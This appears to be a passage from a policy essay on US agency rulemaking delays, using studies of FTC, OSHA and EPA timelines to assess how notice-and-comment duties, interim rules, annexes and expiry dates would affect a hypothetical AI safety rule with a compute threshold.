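The extra time gave the public fuller explanations of rules. In a sample of rules from the National Park Service, the average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014. In one 1959 rule, the agency said only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House.

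These results may be too reassuring about AI rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee measured time from the proposal, so they missed any years spent drafting and any rules that officials never dared to propose. Much of the rise in volume came from new statutes, particularly the Endangered Species Act. That Act's rules are the closest match in the sample to an AI safety rule, because they depend on disputed science. Within a year, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished slightly less than 60% of them but nearly all its other rules.

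Two studies of other agencies also found little ossification. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and reported that their results "largely disconfirm" the ossification thesis. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise?*, found that the EPA generally finished the rules he studied within one and a half to two years, but he warned that the agency might have been avoiding notice and comment for its most contentious subjects.

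In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Richard Pierce replied to the 2012 study. He proposed judging how long is too long by asking people who know what each agency needs to accomplish, and he said that a "veritable army" of them considered ossification a serious problem. Officials who dislike procedure are not neutral on this question, but Pierce is right that the acceptable length depends on the subject, since two years may be acceptable for a hunting rule but too long for a test of AI models.

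### Heavy and light procedures at the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission is a useful comparison because it has made rules under two procedures. In 1975 Congress required it to hold hearings on its main consumer-protection rules if anyone asked, and to allow cross-examination on disputed facts. Congress added more steps in 1980, but for some later subjects it told the commission to use ordinary notice and comment instead.

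Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, timed FTC rules made under the heavier procedures and under ordinary notice and comment. The seven rules made under the heavier procedures took an average of 5.57 years. The twelve made under ordinary notice and comment took an average of 287 days, and half took 190 days or less. In 2002 the FTC proposed changes to its telemarketing rules, received 64,000 comments, held a public forum and issued the final rule in 364 days. It issued a financial privacy rule, which drew 640 comments, 84 days after proposing it.

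Courts expected the commission to answer significant comments on all twelve of the faster rules, so the duty to respond cannot explain most of the gap. The heavier procedures probably don't explain all of it either. Congress had ordered or authorised each of the twelve rules in a specific statute, often with a deadline, which settled many arguments in advance. Before 1975 the commission had no such statutes to rely on, and the ten surviving rules from that period took nearly three years on average.

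The slowest well-documented agency is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the standards OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010 took between 15 months and 19 years to develop. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reported that OSHA took about 50% longer than the EPA and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department.

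| Rules | What the study timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission, ordinary procedure | Proposal to final rule | 287 days on average |
| Federal Trade Commission, heavier procedure | Proposal to final rule | 5.57 years on average |
| Interior Department, 1976 to 1990 | Proposal to final rule | About 65% within one year |
| OSHA, 1981 to 2010 | Developing and issuing a standard | More than 7 years on average |

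### Where the time goes

No study in this literature neatly separates the time a rule spends on answering comments, analysing costs, White House review and preparing for court. Experts and officials told GAO that OSHA's delays came from added procedures, shifting priorities and strict court review. But one of the auditors admitted that in some cases they could not tell why a standard had taken so long, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. Several experts thought court defeats had led OSHA to try to make its standards lawsuit-proof. OSHA officials denied this and said they expected to be sued whatever they did.

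White House review seems to add less time than its critics suggest, at least in the older data. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Johnson found that EPA rules under the most demanding requirements from Congress and the White House took little longer than the others.

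A recent air-quality rule gives a rough idea of how the time divides. Caputo complains that the EPA took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number, the limit on fine particles. But the EPA spent about 19 months on the science and the proposal, from June 2021, when it announced that it would reconsider the limit, to January 2023, when it proposed a new one. It spent about 14 months on everything that followed, including the comments, and published the final rule in March 2024.

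Some of the time spent on comments goes to work the agency should do anyway. If the example agency tests 20 small models because of the laboratory's results, the duty adds months to the schedule, but the agency also learns whether its threshold works.

### A timetable for the example rule

This invented timetable assumes that the agency works steadily and nobody obtains a stay:

| Step | Months | Would the step remain without a duty to respond? |
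|---|---|---|
| Test six models, draft the rule and estimate its costs | 6 | Yes |
| White House review of the proposal | 3 | Yes |
| Comment period | 2 | Yes, if the agency still wanted comments |
| Repeat the outside tests, test 20 more models and write the answers | 5 | Mostly not |
| White House review of the final rule | 3 | Yes |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 2 | Yes |
| Total | 21 | 16 months would remain |

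The ten months from proposal to final rule are close to the Federal Trade Commission's average but optimistic by OSHA's standards. Each White House review is normally limited to 90 days, and a rule with a large economic impact usually cannot take effect for 60 days.

AI would change a great deal in 21 months. The research group METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models could complete tasks eight times as long at the end of the timetable as at the start. METR also saw signs that progress had sped up in 2024. If the doubling time were four months, the tasks would be about 38 times as long.

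Software skill is a poor guide to biological danger. More relevant to the threshold is a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. The figure can only illustrate the problem, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months and the data ended in 2023.

If the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that needed 10^26 operations when the agency began work would need only about 1.6 × 10^25 when the rule took effect. If the agency skipped the five months spent responding to public evidence, the model would need 2.5 × 10^25. Either way, a developer could match the capability of the models that worried the agency while staying far below the threshold.

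The larger error would come over the next three years, as the computing needed fell by another factor of about 23. Whether the agency had an easy way to change the number would matter much more than the five months it spent on answers.

Other parts of the rule would last longer:

| Part of the example rule | Would it go stale? |
|---|---|
| The 10^26 threshold | Yes. Smaller models would catch up, while more harmless models would cross the line as developers used more computing. |
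| A named set of test questions | Yes. Questions can leak into training data, and eventually every new model may score well on them. |
| The 50% pass mark | Yes, because it has meaning only for those questions. |
| The duty to test for dangerous biological help before release | No |
| The duty to compare people who use the model with people who don't | No, because the comparison group can use whatever tools are common at the time. |
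| Counting fine-tuning towards the total computing | No, for as long as the rule uses a computing threshold |

The agency could also save time without giving up any scrutiny by starting experiments early, since they would take most of the five months. Omaar objected to computing thresholds in 2024, so officials should expect that complaint and could start testing smaller models before the comment period closes. AI tools could also shorten the sorting, but that would save less time.

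### Interim final rules

An interim final rule is the quickest way to make a binding requirement. If the agency had good cause to skip the usual comment period, it could issue the example rule after nine months of drafting and White House review, or sooner in an emergency, and take comments afterwards. But the public would lose the chance to catch a mistake before the rule took effect.

People disagree about whether the later comments get a fair hearing. In 1980, the D.C. Circuit doubted that officials would be as open to comments once a rule was in force. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court considered interim rules that let more employers with religious objections leave contraception out of their staff's health insurance. The departments took comments after issuing the rules, then adopted final versions. An appeals court had struck down both versions,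 partly because it concluded that the departments had not kept an open mind, since they had changed almost nothing and relied on essentially the same arguments.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas wrote that the departments had given notice, taken comments and stated their reasons, and that they did not have to do so in the usual order. He found that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require open-mindedness, and he cited *Vermont Yankee* as a reason not to add that requirement. Kristin Hickman and Mark Thomson criticised the decision because agencies become more committed to a rule as they develop it, and less likely to change it when people object.

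Levin accepts that their concern has force but would not bring back the open-mind test. Agency heads often take office with strong views, and he doubts judges should push them to change a rule just to look receptive. He would have preferred the Court to rely on the duty to respond, since the departments had answered the comments and a judge could check whether the answers were reasonable. He also notes that challengers can ask a court to suspend an interim rule at once. A lower court had blocked the contraception rules for the whole period before the Supreme Court's decision.

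But relying on the duty to respond works only if the agency later issues a final rule, and Levin says that agencies often fail to replace their interim rules. In a December 2012 report, Congress's auditors examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a prior proposal. The agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but on 26 of those they neither issued a follow-up rule nor otherwise responded. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule.

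An emergency procedure can also require so much evidence that it saves little time. Congress gave OSHA the power to issue emergency standards for urgent hazards. Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012) reported that OSHA had not used this power since 1983 because the evidence required by the statute was difficult to compile. OSHA used it again during the COVID-19 pandemic, but in January 2022 the Supreme Court halted its emergency standard on vaccination and testing at large employers.

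### Technical annexes

The agency could put the stable duties in the main rule and the threshold, questions and pass mark in an annex that it reviews every six months. Because the annex would bind developers, each change would normally need notice and comment, but the agency could allow just 30 days for comment and limit comments to the proposed change.

This would narrow the debate, because the agency would discuss only whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 2 × 10^25, and not a commenter's objection that computing is the wrong measure altogether. Short deadlines would also favour developers, who have staff to watch for each update, over university laboratories, which might miss one.

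Frequent updates take work too. From 1960 the Fish and Wildlife Service issued new hunting and fishing rules for individual wildlife refuges every year, and it did not regularly ask for comments on them until 1977. Yackee and Yackee report that by the early 1980s it had decided that yearly publication cost too much, and it moved to permanent rules.

An agency could update a threshold with less work by using a formula. Each year, the Federal Trade Commission uses a formula in the statute to adjust the size above which companies must report a merger, without taking comments. The example rule could likewise halve its threshold every eight months. People could challenge the formula when the agency proposed it, but the agency would not have to defend each new number. A fixed formula would be risky for AI because errors would accumulate. If the true halving time were 14 months, after three years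 the threshold would be nearly four times too low and would cover many harmless models. The agency should review the formula against new test results at least once a year.

### Expiry dates

A rule could also expire after, say, two years unless the agency renewed it through notice and comment. The agency would then have to answer new evidence without waiting for a petition. The laboratory could cite its nine high-scoring models during the renewal, and the agency would have to explain why if it kept the old threshold.

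An expiry date does not reduce scrutiny of a rule when the agency adopts it, but it can remove scrutiny when the rule ends, because an agency that lets a rule lapse instead of repealing it may not have to explain anything. In January 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a plan under which most of its regulations would have expired unless officials reviewed them in time. The next administration withdrew the plan in 2022 before it took effect.

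For that reason, it would be safer to put the expiry date on the annex than on the duty to test. The law could set a default, such as a lower threshold, that applies if the agency misses the deadline, so that both developers and safety groups have a reason to press for the review. An expiry date would also be a good remedy for neglected interim rules. New York's 90-day limit on emergency rules, for example, gives officials a strong reason to deal with the comments.

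### Written answers without court review

Congress could keep the duty to answer but remove the right to sue over the answer. Transport safety has a similar system. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, but the Board cannot force the Secretary to agree.

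For the example rule, Congress could give the agency 60 days after the comment period to publish its answers, and bar courts from cancelling the rule because an answer was inadequate. Officials would no longer need to write answers that could withstand a hostile judge's review. But the agency could then tell the laboratory only that it "believed the threshold was appropriate", and nobody could make it say more. Most commenters lack the investigators and public reputation that the Board can put behind its recommendations.

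The loss would be smaller if an outside body could reject an empty answer, as California's Office of Administrative Law can. Nothing would be lost where courts already lack that power, as with export controls on AI models. If those controls took effect at once and Congress gave Commerce 60 days to answer comments on them, the requirement would add scrutiny without delaying the controls.
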